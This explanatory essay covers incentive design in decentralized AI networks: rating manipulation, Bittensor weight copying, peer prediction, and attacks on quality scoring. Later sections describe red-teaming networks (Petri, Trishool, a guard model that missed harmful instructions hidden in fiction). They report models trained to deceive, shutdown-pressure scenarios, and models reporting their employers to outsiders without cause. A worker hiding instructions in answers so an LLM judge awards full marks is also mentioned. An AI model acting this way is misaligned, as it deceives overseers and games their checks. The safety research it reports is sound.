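Suppose an agent has ten ratings that average 80, and its owner wants an average of 90. If ratings can't exceed 100, the owner needs ten new ratings of 100, because (10 × 80 + 10 × 100) / 20 = 90. At the median costs in the table, those ten ratings would cost 2.7 cents on Base or 55 cents on Ethereum. If ratings have no upper limit, a single rating of 190 is enough, because (10 × 80 + 190) / 11 = 90.

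Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t* takes either *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) new ratings of 100 or a single rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. A long record of honest ratings increases the number of ratings the first method needs but does little against the second, because the registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸ in either direction. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

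Using the median would stop the single extreme rating from moving the score, but it wouldn't stop an operator who can afford ten or eleven cheap names. If all ten original ratings are exactly 80, adding one rating of 190 leaves the median at 80, and so does adding nine ratings of 100 instead. A tenth rating of 100 raises it to 90, and an eleventh raises it to 100. Limiting ratings to a fixed scale has the same weakness.

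Requiring proof of payment would make each name more expensive. If a reviewer must first buy a $1 service from the agent, a competitor who wants to submit ten bad ratings has to pay its rival $10. The agent's owner, however, can pay itself through ten accounts and lose only the fees, which would be about 50 cents if the network kept 5% of each payment. The network would also have to verify the payments. ERC-8004 already lets reviewers attach a proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

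Requiring a deposit for each rating would put more of the owner's money at risk. At $5 per rating, ten fake ratings would tie up $50, which the owner would lose only if somebody proved the ratings fake. If the chance of that is 10%, the average loss is $5, which is still little for an agent that could earn hundreds of dollars from a better score. Honest customers would have to pay the deposit too, and many wouldn't bother, since they earn nothing from a review. Somebody would also have to decide which ratings are fake, and if other reviewers decide by vote, the operator with the most names can win that vote too.

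## Why would evaluators do the work instead of copying each other?

An evaluator that uses only one name may still not evaluate anything. Testing takes computing time and someone has to design the tests, while the other evaluators' scores are often readable on the ledger. Many networks also have no answer key to check scores against, so they pay evaluators more the closer their scores are to everyone else's, and an evaluator that copies the others will match them almost perfectly.

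### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Bittensor's scoring rule is called Yuma Consensus. According to Bittensor's documentation, the blockchain's software repeats these steps at regular intervals:

1. Each evaluator divides a total weight of 1 among the workers, with more for the better ones.
2. For each worker, the software finds the highest weight that at least half of the stake supports. An evaluator counts as supporting every weight up to the one it gave. The result is the worker's *consensus weight*.
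3. The software cuts any higher weight down to the consensus weight.
4. Workers share their part of the rewards in proportion to the weights that remain, with each evaluator's weights counted by stake.
5. Evaluators share their part according to their stake and how much of their weight survived the cut.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo score workers A and B. Only Cleo, who holds 25% of the stake, supports a weight of 0.9 for worker A. Ada and Cleo, who together hold 65%, both support 0.6, so A's consensus weight is 0.6. Only Ben supports 0.5 for worker B, but he and Ada both support 0.4, so B's consensus weight is 0.4.

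| Evaluator | Stake | Weights for A and B | Weights after cutting | Total left | Share of evaluators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 44.9% |
| Ben | 35% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.9 | 35.4% |
| Cleo | 25% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.7 | 19.7% |

At the default settings, pay per token of stake is proportional to the total left. These shares are for one round, but the standard formula also smooths pay over time, typically giving the latest round a weight of 10% and earlier rounds a combined 90%.

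The software never raises a weight, but an evaluator who gives one worker too little can also lose pay, because the remaining weight goes to another worker, where the software may cut it. If Cleo had reported 0.6 and 0.4, her share of the pay would have been 25.9%.

The rule is meant to stop evaluators from favoring their own workers, and it relies on the evaluators who hold most of the stake to be honest. If Cleo owns worker A, the cut limits how much she can help it and reduces her pay. But the software applies the same cut, and reduces her pay by the same amount, if she gave A a high weight because she had tested it more thoroughly than the other evaluators had.

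### Why copying paid better than testing

Now suppose that Dan, who has very little stake, tests nothing and submits the last published consensus, 0.6 and 0.4. If the consensus stays the same, he keeps his full weight of 1.0. The three evaluators who did the testing keep a stake-weighted average of 0.89. Dan therefore earns about 12% more per token than they do, and he has no testing costs.

Copying other evaluators instead of doing the work is called weight copying. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, confirms that many large evaluators used to do this. They waited for the others' weights to appear, calculated the consensus and submitted it, which earned them more per token than any single honest evaluator earned.

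Good returns also attract more stake. Token holders can back an evaluator with their tokens and receive most of the earnings, while the evaluator keeps a commission (18% by default in 2024). Taostats' *Weight Copying* describes another motive. On some subnets, workers ignore requests from evaluators with little stake, so a newcomer can't test them properly until it has attracted backers. Copying gives it good returns to show potential backers.

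Copying also concentrates influence. Mentat Minds points out in a commentary on Bittensor that one evaluator with unusual scores can move the consensus much further when many of the others are copying. For example, if copiers hold 60% of the stake and follow the consensus of the remaining 40%, evaluators with just over 20% of the stake decide the result. If the copiers instead repeat the last published consensus, it can't change, because 60% of the stake supports the old weights and at most 40% supports anything higher. A worker whose answers got worse would keep its pay, and an evaluator who reported this would earn less.

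### What hiding the scores could achieve

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) is a working paper from the Opentensor Foundation, which at the time ran the computers that wrote Bittensor's ledger. In its model, an evaluator decides each round whether to pay for testing, which reveals the workers' quality, and then chooses what weights to report. The evaluator wants to maximize its total pay over time, minus the cost of testing. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that an evaluator earns the most in a single round by reporting exactly the consensus.

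Opentensor's paper proposes commit-reveal, in which evaluators submit sealed scores and open them later, so a copier has only old scores to copy. Opentensor didn't try to punish evaluators whose scores look copied, because copying is hard to define. An evaluator whose scores follow another's with a delay may be copying, or may be honest and have a slow connection.

To test this, Opentensor added an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake to recorded data from 30 subnets, covering about two days in May 2024. The copier always submitted the latest consensus it could see. Opentensor then looked for the shortest hiding period at which the copier would earn less per token than the median evaluator:

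| Shortest hiding period that was enough | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 6 hours | 3 |
| 8.4 to 10.8 hours | 6 |
| 13.2 to 15.6 hours | 4 |
| 22.8 hours | 2 |
| None found | 10 |

The copier's pay stayed above 82% of the median on every subnet. At 82%, a copier would earn more by delegating its tokens to an honest evaluator and paying the 18% commission. Opentensor therefore expected some copiers to remain.

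The simulation probably makes hiding look more effective than it was, because it compares pay and ignores the cost of testing. On five subnets where hiding worked, the copier still earned about 95% of the median with a long enough hiding period. An honest evaluator who spent more than 5% of its income on testing would have been worse off than the copier. The simulation also used recorded weights that included those of any copiers already on the network, and it didn't let other evaluators react to the new copier.

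Copiers had the largest advantage on subnets where evaluators disagreed most, because the software cuts weights that exceed the consensus. Ada, Ben and Cleo lose 11% of their weight on average because they disagree with one another. Dan loses only as much as the consensus has moved since he copied it. If it has moved from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the software cuts his old weights to 0.4 and 0.4. He keeps 0.8 and earns less than the testers, assuming they still average 0.89. If it has moved only to 0.55 and 0.45, he keeps 0.95 and still earns more. Hiding the weights therefore makes copying less profitable than testing only if rankings change more during the hiding period than honest evaluators disagree.

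The paper's theorem covers only the seal. It states that nobody can read sealed weights early or replace them without an impractical amount of computation. A separate proposition covers copying, but only in an artificial case where a coin toss decides each round which of two workers is better, and every other evaluator tests honestly and gets the same result. A copier using last round's weights would be wrong half the time. With the numbers above, it would keep 1.0 in half the rounds and 0.8 in the rest, losing 10% of its pay on average. Testing would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

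Real rankings usually change more slowly than they would if a coin toss decided them. The result also covers only one round, and Opentensor lists extending it to long-term earnings as an open problem. Even the single-round proof has a gap. It assumes that the highest possible pay differs between the two rankings, but it needs to assume instead that the best report for one ranking earns less under the other.

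A companion paper, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), proposes "liquid alpha", which changes how quickly evaluators' pay responds to new weights, separately for each worker. In a simulation with a large change in one worker's quality, it cut a copier's share of the pay by about a quarter. With a small change, it cut the share by 6% at first but helped the copier after eight rounds. On eight real subnets, it shortened the necessary hiding period by two to eight rounds of about 72 minutes each. On other subnets, neither method was enough.

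### Time-locked scores in 2026

Bittensor's current version of commit-reveal uses a time lock. An evaluator's software encrypts the weights, and the decryption key will come from a future random value published by drand, a public network that releases a new one every three seconds. According to Bittensor's *Timelock*, nobody can decrypt the weights before that value appears, and the blockchain then decrypts them automatically.

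In earlier versions, evaluators had to reveal their own weights. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that they could wait until others had done so and keep their own hidden if revealing them would reduce their pay. The automatic version removes this choice by revealing the weights for them.

Each subnet's owner decides whether to use the feature and how long to hide the weights. In October 2025, the documentation listed it as off by default, with a hiding period of one round, or about 72 minutes, for owners who turned it on. In Opentensor's simulation, that was long enough on only five of the 30 subnets. A longer period delays new workers' scores, so the owner has to protect newcomers from removal for longer. Otherwise, a good worker could lose its place before its first scores appear.

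Bittensor's documentation warns that hiding weights prevents copying only if the rankings change while they are hidden. If the rankings are too stable, "nothing can prevent weight copying", although the same page also calls copying "impossible" with commit-reveal. The documentation advises owners to design subnets in which workers have to keep improving. This may suit a competition to build better models, but constantly changing rankings are no use to a customer who wants the same reliable model every day.

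Some evidence suggests that copying has become less profitable. In August 2025, TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quoted TrustedStake, a company that manages customers' stake, as saying the difference in returns between copiers and other evaluators was "now negligible". TrustedStake was promoting its own service and credited it with part of the improvement. Even if the claim is right, a copier that earns the same returns without paying for testing still makes more profit.

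### Sharing scores in private

A time lock can't stop an evaluator from sharing its weights before sealing them. Cleo can send hers to Ben privately, and Ben can seal the same numbers. When the blockchain opens both sets, they look just like the work of two careful evaluators who reached the same result.

Both sides may gain from such a deal. If testing costs each evaluator $100 a day and four of them each pay Cleo $30 for her weights, she makes a profit of $20 before she earns anything from Bittensor, and each buyer saves $70. The network then counts five opinions that all rest on Cleo's testing.

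Sharing can also raise the seller's pay from the network. In the earlier example, Cleo kept only 0.7 of her weight because she was alone in rating worker A so highly. If Ben copies her, the two have 60% of the stake and the consensus becomes 0.9 and 0.1. Even if Cleo's scores are wrong, she and Ben both keep their full weight, while Ada's falls from 1.0 to 0.7.

Some subnets have started to deny copiers the data they need, according to Taostats. But somebody then has to decide who is a copier, and Mentat Minds objects that this makes the network less neutral.

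Networks that check calculations can require evidence that evaluators did the work. VeriLLM, for example, makes evaluators reveal parts of their results. It also makes checks look like ordinary jobs, so that participants can't skip the work only during checks. An evaluator could still get the results from a friend. The method also doesn't work for opinions about quality, since an honest opinion needn't match anybody else's.

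### When only one evaluator is right

Several networks outside Bittensor also pay for agreement. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) describes one that pays evaluators more the closer their scores are to the stake-weighted consensus, and Yang and colleagues reward scores close to the median. The platform for running language models described in *PolyLink* (2025) goes further and takes part of an evaluator's stake if its score is too far from the median.

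Suppose PolyLink's limit is 15 points and five evaluators score a summary. Four skim it and give it 80, while the fifth reads it carefully, notices that it describes a chapter that doesn't exist, and gives it 20. The median is 80, so the careful evaluator is 60 points away and loses stake. A score of 20 is safe only if at least two of the others also find the mistake. An evaluator who knows the others usually skim does better by giving 80 too.

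Yang and colleagues rely on a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. The truth can be a Schelling point if everyone tests carefully, but so can a round number, the worker's reputation or the score its developer advertises, and these take less effort to find.

Bittensor's rule has the same weakness with new workers. If Cleo is the first to discover an excellent newcomer and gives it a weight of 0.3, the newcomer's consensus weight stays at zero until evaluators with half of the stake also give it some weight. Until then, the default settings cut her 0.3 to zero. Bittensor's documentation says the full penalty may be undesirable for this reason, and subnet owners can lower it.

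The penalty gives some protection against dishonest evaluators. In Bittensor's simulations, honest participants with 60% of the stake could keep that share if their workers did at least 73% of the useful work, compared with 78% without the penalty.

### Paying for agreement that chance can't explain

*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that compare evaluators' reports and try to make honesty the most profitable choice. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005. Their rule pays an evaluator according to how well its report predicts another evaluator's report. This works because seeing good or bad quality changes what an evaluator should expect others to have seen.

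*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of a plumber's customers. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. From these figures, Alice, one of the customers, can work out that there is an 87% chance another customer was satisfied if she was satisfied herself, and a 39% chance if she wasn't. She is paid $1.54 if her review and another customer's are both positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ.

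If Alice was satisfied, she expects to earn $1.34 (0.87 × $1.54) for saying so and only 34 cents (0.13 × $2.62) for complaining. If she wasn't, she expects $1.60 for complaining and 60 cents for praise. As long as the other customer is honest, honesty earns her a dollar more in both cases.

But the customers can earn more if they all ignore what they saw. An honest customer earns about $1.40 on average, while customers who always praise the plumber earn $1.54 and those who always complain earn $2.62. Both habits are *equilibria*, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change. They are *uninformative* because the reviews no longer depend on the plumber's work.

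Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, study a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh that makes such habits worthless. Two evaluators mark several summaries as good or bad. They earn $1 if they agree on a summary that both have marked, but lose $1 if one evaluator's mark on a second summary matches the other's mark on a third. They don't know in advance which summaries the rule will use for which purpose. The average payment is

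probability of agreeing on the same summary − probability of agreeing on different summaries.

In one of the paper's examples, two honest evaluators reviewing the same summary both see good work 40% of the time and both see bad work 30% of the time, so they agree 70% of the time. Each sees good work 55% of the time, so on different summaries they agree 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, of the time. Their average pay is the difference, 19.5 cents.

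The same formula gives the pay for other behavior:

| What the evaluators do | Agreement on the same summary | Agreement on different summaries | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test and report honestly | 70% | 50.5% | 19.5 cents |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One tests, and the other always says "good" | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| One tests, and the other secretly copies the marks | 100% | 50.5% | 49.5 cents |
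| Both say "good" only to the longer half of the summaries | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

Under peer prediction, always giving the same mark earns nothing. But secret copying earns more than twice as much as honest testing, so peer prediction doesn't solve the problem of private sharing. Two evaluators who judge summaries only by their length earn even more.

### Why shortcuts can still win

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that the shortcut based on length is an example of a general problem. Evaluators can nearly always agree more reliably on something easy to observe, such as an essay's length or formatting, than on its quality. A payment rule based only on the reports can't distinguish reports about quality from reports about formatting. They prove that no such rule can guarantee that honest testing is always the best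 outcome for everyone, unless its designer knows in advance what pattern honest reports should have.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works less well on finer scales. When evaluators grade from 1 to 5, someone who thinks an essay deserves a 1 also expects that others may give it a 2. Under the rule, evaluators can both earn more by reporting a 1 whether they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given one another. The rule's guarantee applied to only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and to none with more. They propose a new rule that also pays for pairs of different grades that often occur together, but using it requires knowing or learning which pairs these are.

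Coarse rating scales can also be a problem. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) consider evaluators who have a detailed impression of quality but can only answer yes or no, so each must decide how good something has to be for a yes. For several well-known rules, most of the equilibria in the simpler theory disappear. They also designed a rule with more stable equilibria.

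Peer prediction is expensive when false results are rare. *It Takes Two* (2024) adapts peer prediction to the verifier's dilemma, in which evaluators stop checking because they almost never find anything wrong. But under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, if 1% of results are false and both evaluators find every error, they agree 100% of the time on the same result and 98.02% of the time on different ones. The average payment is the difference, about 2 cents for each dollar at stake, and careful evaluators earn nothing if no results are false.

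Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which participants reported honestly and one in which they settled on uninformative reports. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cautions that participants in one experiment only had to report a signal they had received, which took little effort, and that nobody had told them honesty was an equilibrium.

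*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer. A 0.135-billion-parameter expert was enough to help an 8-billion-parameter model recover most of the truthfulness it had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

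Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium if all models start with the same expectations about one another's answers. If their expectations differ, the result holds approximately when the pool of models is large and varied. But a mistake that many models share also helps predict their answers, and Kohli's nine AI judges shared many mistakes. The experiments also didn't include strangers who could pay one another to give false answers.

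Payment rules can prevent some simple forms of collusion. With at least four evaluators, Jurca and Faltings' rule can make constant praise or constant complaints unstable by paying evaluators the most when they agree with all but one of the others. But if all the evaluators can coordinate and compensate one another, or if one operator controls all their identities, no payment rule works, because the group will choose whichever reports bring in the most money. The 2022 survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* concludes that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible.

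Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method, which they developed for courses where students grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant also grades a random sample of the essays. A student's reward for grading an essay depends on agreeing with the assistant if the essay is in the sample, and is fixed otherwise. Suppose careful grading costs a student 10 cents of effort and raises the chance of agreeing with the assistant from 50% to 80%. If the assistant grades one essay in ten, a bonus of more than $3.33 for agreement makes careful grading worthwhile, whatever the other students do.

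They prove that checking evaluators against a teaching assistant's grades alone takes fewer trusted grades than combining those grades with any existing peer-prediction rule they considered. Opentensor suggested a similar method for Bittensor, using occasional tests with known answers, but left it for later work. A university can appoint its teaching assistants, but participants in a permissionless network would have to agree on whom to trust with the grading, and those graders would influence everyone else's pay.

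## Can a network score quality or safety when no answer key exists?

A competent reader can usually recognize a good summary without an answer key. A program can't grade one by comparing it word for word with another, because two good summaries of the same manuscript may not share a single sentence. Proof that the promised model ran doesn't show that its summary is good, so a reader still has to judge it. Hiring a person to do this would often cost more than the summary itself, so a network that handles thousands of cheap jobs has to leave most of the judging to AI models.

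A worker is then paid for getting a high score from the judge, and there are often easier ways to get one than writing a good summary. If the judge measures how closely a summary resembles the manuscript, the worker can copy a few of the manuscript's sentences. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the worker can add padding. If the judge is a language model, the worker can hide an instruction in the summary to award full marks. The network may therefore pay for bad work even if every evaluator runs the agreed judge and reports its scores accurately.

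### Proof of Quality

Proof of Quality judges the output instead of checking the computation, because judging takes less computation. The network sends each answer to a few randomly chosen evaluators, who run small scoring models, and combines their scores into a consensus score that helps to set the worker's pay. Despite the method's name, this score doesn't prove anything about the answer. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well the method works with bad and dishonest evaluators in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*.

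In the experiment, five small language models answered 200 questions about short passages and summarized 200 news articles, producing 2,000 outputs. Five scoring models then rated how close each output was in meaning to a reference answer. The evaluators therefore had an answer key. Evaluating a summary of a new manuscript would be harder because there would be no reference summary to compare it with.

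To measure true quality, the researchers counted the words an output shared with the same reference. This measure is crude. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "It is Paris", only one of the three words matches, so the correct answer gets 5 out of 10. The table shows how closely the evaluators' scores followed this measure, from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfectly reversed scores). The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

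| Source of the score | All outputs | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single evaluator overall | 0.754 | 0.872 | 0.519 |
| Worst single evaluator | −0.487 | −0.635 | 0.071 |
| Mean of all five | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.514 |
| Median of all five | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.542 |
| Trimmed mean of all five | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.545 |

When scoring answers to questions, one evaluator tended to give better answers lower scores, though no one was trying to cheat. This made the mean of the evaluators' scores a worse guide to quality, but the median did almost as well as the best evaluator, and using it didn't require knowing which evaluator was best. On summaries, the task closest to open-ended work, even the best combination of scores accounted for only about 30% of the differences in measured quality. The quality measure may be partly responsible, since a good summary can use different words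 from the reference.

The payment rule also rewards speed, which helped TinyLlama, the smallest and fastest of the five models. It averaged 0.205 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.541 for the best model, but earned 92% as much per job. An owner who wanted to maximize income per hour might well choose TinyLlama.

### Four attacks on the consensus

Tian and colleagues then made some of the evaluators dishonest and simulated 5,000 jobs for each combination of attack and defense, with three evaluators per job. Depending on the attack, the dishonest evaluators added random errors to their scores, raised every score by a fixed amount (boosting), lowered every score (sabotage), or occasionally made a large change in a random direction. The fourth defense, an adaptive mean, gives more weight to evaluators whose past scores were close to the consensus.

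With 80% of the evaluators dishonest, workers' average pay changed as follows:

| Attack | Mean | Median or trimmed mean | Adaptive mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Sabotage | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Boosting | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median and trimmed mean gave identical results because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one. Both did worse than the plain mean against sabotage and boosting. When four of the five evaluators are dishonest, any group of three includes at least two of them, so they always control the middle score. The mean still factors in the honest evaluator's score in the 60% of jobs where that evaluator takes part.

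These figures therefore describe a network that attackers already control. The median does better when most evaluators are honest, but a committee of three can still have a dishonest majority by chance. If two of the five evaluators were dishonest, this would happen in 30% of jobs.

The adaptive mean failed for a different reason. It raises an evaluator's weight whenever their score is within 5 points of the consensus on a 10-point scale, which nearly every score is. Most weights can therefore rise to the maximum, making the adaptive mean an ordinary mean. The attackers' scores also influence the consensus used to set the weights. Tian and colleagues suggest adding occasional tasks with more reliable grading, much like the teaching assistant's sample.

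Random errors hardly changed average pay in the simulation, but errors in both directions cancel out in an average, so a good worker may still lose pay and a bad one gain it. The simulation's dishonest evaluators treated all workers alike, whereas real ones would favor their own workers. It also didn't test workers who write answers to fool the scoring models, which is another likely form of cheating.

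### More measures, more ways to cheat

Judging several aspects of an answer might make its score harder to game. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (March 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, combines six measures: closeness in meaning to a reference (25% of the score), length and formatting (20%), the fit between question and answer (15%), agreement among evaluators (15%), the model's general reputation (15%), and its value for money (10%).

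The combined score correlated less strongly with measured quality (0.513) than the best single evaluator did (0.754). On questions, better answers tended to get lower marks for both fit and agreement. Removing these two measures raised the correlation to 0.760, barely above the best single evaluator's, and the researchers chose what to remove using the same 2,000 outputs on which they report the improvement. On summaries, the removal made no real difference. Identifying which measures to drop would also require reference answers, which a network may not have.

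Tian and colleagues warn that workers may optimize for the evaluator instead of the user, and their improved score makes this easier. After the removal, reputation, value for money, length and formatting make up 64% of the score, and a wrong answer can score well on all of them. These measures predict quality as long as workers answer honestly. Once pay depends on them, a worker can score well by claiming to run a well-regarded model and returning a neatly formatted wrong answer.

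### Letting workers rank one another

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than giving one answer a mark out of 10. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network based on this idea, in which every participant is both a worker and an evaluator:

1. Each participant's model answers the customer's question.
2. Participants receive random pairs of answers written by others. Their models explain the strengths and weaknesses of each answer in a few sentences and pick the better one.
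3. Software uses these choices to estimate a strength for each answer. An answer with strength *a* should beat one with strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*), so an answer of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons.
4. The customer gets the strongest answer. Choices by participants with better records count for more.

Fortytwo's own team tested this with 35 copies of three large open models, although its counts for each model add up to 36. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the ranking chose the right answer 85.90% of the time. A majority vote among the same models was right 68.69% of the time, or on about 34 fewer questions. Leaving out the written explanations reduced the ranking's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points.

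Ranking can beat voting when most models make the same mistake but one gives a better argument. In one of the paper's examples, a glove falls from a car on a bridge. The majority answered that it drifted 5 km down the river, while the ranking chose an answer in which it was still on the bridge.

The participants couldn't see GPQA's answer key, so the experiment is good evidence that models can sometimes recognize a correct answer by comparing arguments. It doesn't show whether they can recognize a faithful summary, since a summary that invents a chapter may read better than one that doesn't. Larin and colleagues estimate that the method costs about 40 times as much as running one model once, yet in their own comparison a single model, Grok 4, scored 87.7%. The estimate may also be too low, because it allows for only about 100 comparisons per question. According to the paper's introduction,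 each participant makes three comparisons for every answer, or 105 in total, which would raise the cost to more than 200 times that of a single run.

### A cat on the roof

Larin and colleagues also report that "adversarial" prompts reduced Fortytwo's accuracy by only 0.12 points, compared with an average of 6.20 for other models. The researchers added an irrelevant remark to each question, such as one about a hungry cat on a roof, and relabeled the answers, for example with Z, X, C and V instead of A to D. This tests whether a model is easily distracted. Nobody tried to make the models give a wrong answer, and no participant cheated.

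The comparison also contains an arithmetic error. The accuracy figures for the five other models show an average drop of 5.59 points, not 6.20, and two of the models lost only 1.20.

In a separate test, some participants ranked answers at random or dishonestly. Larin and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 70% with up to 30% of such participants. That share is below the classical limit of one third, although they describe the result as exceeding it. An accuracy of 70% would also be only slightly better than the majority vote.

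To catch participants who promote one another's answers, Fortytwo tracks how often each one ranks another's answers in the top half. In a group of 35, random choices would produce a rate of about 51%. Above roughly 62%, the network sharply reduces the pair's influence. This rule would stop two cheats who always support each other, but it would also penalize honest participants who recognize good work. If an excellent worker deserves a place in the top half 80% of the time, an evaluator who consistently puts it there would lose about 84% of its influence at the mildest of the typical settings. Two cheats could avoid any penalty by supporting each other only 60% of the time.

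### Paying strangers to find dangerous behavior

Safety tests face the same difficulty, because whether a model has behaved badly is often a matter of judgment. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates much of this testing. A researcher describes a scenario in plain language. One AI model then plays the user and simulates email, files or other tools, while the model under test responds. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation for deception, power-seeking and other worrying behavior. Anthropic released the tool with 111 scenarios, which it used to test 14 models.

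Petri's judge isn't entirely reliable. When the same judge scored a set of conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 appeared to judge models from its own developer more leniently than other judges did. Petri also depends on people for good scenarios, because the models of the time were poor at inventing realistic ones.

Trishool, a subnet of Bittensor, pays participants to write these scenarios. *6,000 Hours of Red-Teaming* (2026), a report by Astroware, the company that built Trishool, describes 32 contests held over ten weeks. The contests attracted 392 "red-teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and produced 200 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI companion comforts a grieving widow whose therapist wants her to stop using it. If she agrees to therapy, the company will shut the companion down. A second version removes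 the shutdown threat, so researchers can see whether the threat changes the AI's advice. Many of the scenarios come in such pairs, so the set contains fewer than 200 separate ideas.

According to Astroware, participants first tried to find faults in one another's scenarios. Software then looked for duplicates by comparing wording and meaning. In a final check, each scenario had to state a prediction that a test could disprove, describe a realistic setting and explain how to provoke the behavior. Roughly 40% of candidate scenarios failed at one of these stages. Astroware doesn't say how many of those were duplicates or attempts to cheat.

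The 40% probably doesn't cover every submission, because it implies about 333 candidates, while TAO Daily's *How Trishool Scales Anthropic’s Petri Framework through Bittensor* refers to thousands of raw scenarios. If there were at least 2,000, the network rejected 90% or more. The listed criteria also allow cheating. A reviewer can check all of them by reading the scenario, so a participant could meet them with a convincing story that has never made any model misbehave.

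### Has anyone used the results?

Astroware published the 200 scenarios for anyone to use and proposed adding them to Petri. That proposal was still open in March 2026. Astroware compared its contribution with Petri's original 111 scenarios, but Petri already had 181 by January, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Trishool doesn't appear in Meridian Labs' list of changes up to version 3.0.9, but this is only weak evidence that its scenarios weren't added, because such a list needn't name every new scenario. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri, but that doesn't show that the institute uses Trishool's scenarios.

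The evidence of demand is better for Trishool's next product, a "guard" model that screens requests for attempts to get around an AI's safety rules. TAO Daily's *Chutes Adopts Trishool’s Halo Guard in a Major Bittensor Product Deployment* reports that Chutes, another Bittensor service, deployed it in two of its products. TAO Daily's *Trishool (SN23) Just Got Accepted Into Anthropic’s Claude Partner Network* reports that Trishool has also joined Anthropic's partner network, but membership in a commercial program doesn't mean that Anthropic has adopted Trishool's tests.

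The guard model gives participants a more definite target. They earn rewards for finding harmful inputs that it fails to flag, and Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* explains that confirmed examples go into the model's training data. Participants found, for example, that it missed harmful instructions inside fictional stories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026) reports that a later version matched or beat the leading open guard models at about a tenth of their size. Somebody still has to confirm that an input is harmful. Otherwise, a participant could collect rewards by submitting harmless requests and claiming that the guard should have blocked them.

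### Aurelius and the problem of judging the judges

Aurelius is a proposal for a similar network that would produce data for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Workers would try to provoke bad behavior from AI models, and evaluators would judge the workers' findings. Its developers argue that AI companies' own methods rely on too few people to write prompts and judge results. They posted their plan on a forum for alignment researchers and asked for criticism.

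A reader objected that a reward system doesn't ensure that judges reward the right thing. An AI manipulative enough to break other models might also manipulate the people whose judgments the network depends on, and honest evaluators could lose their stakes. The reader asked whether the plan "just moves from the ai alignment problem to the aurelius alignment problem".

The developers replied that workers would compete against misaligned models, not evaluators, and that evaluators would reward whatever the protocol defined as valuable. They then asked readers how to define "valuable." This left the objection unanswered, because a worker that understands the definition better than its authors did can satisfy it with worthless data. The developers also planned to put the definition into a Python script. The script would apply the same rule to everyone, but workers who could read it could look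 for high-scoring but useless outputs.

### Finding a failure and certifying safety

A network needs to trust its evaluators much less to show that a model is unsafe than to show that it is safe. Suppose a stranger claims that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in a certain conversation. The chatbot's developer can repeat the conversation several times and have a doctor read the answers. If the chatbot does give that advice, it doesn't matter whether the stranger was honest, used ten names or cared only about the reward. It also doesn't matter how many other evaluators voted against the stranger.

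An expert, such as a doctor, still needs to review the conversation. In Anthropic's tests, some models reported their employer to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said the dumping was harmless. A hasty judge might have praised the models for exposing wrongdoing. A participant can also push a model so hard toward bad behavior that the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Early versions of Petri sometimes did this by repeatedly pressuring the model under test. But each of these disputes concerns a single conversation, which experts can read in full.

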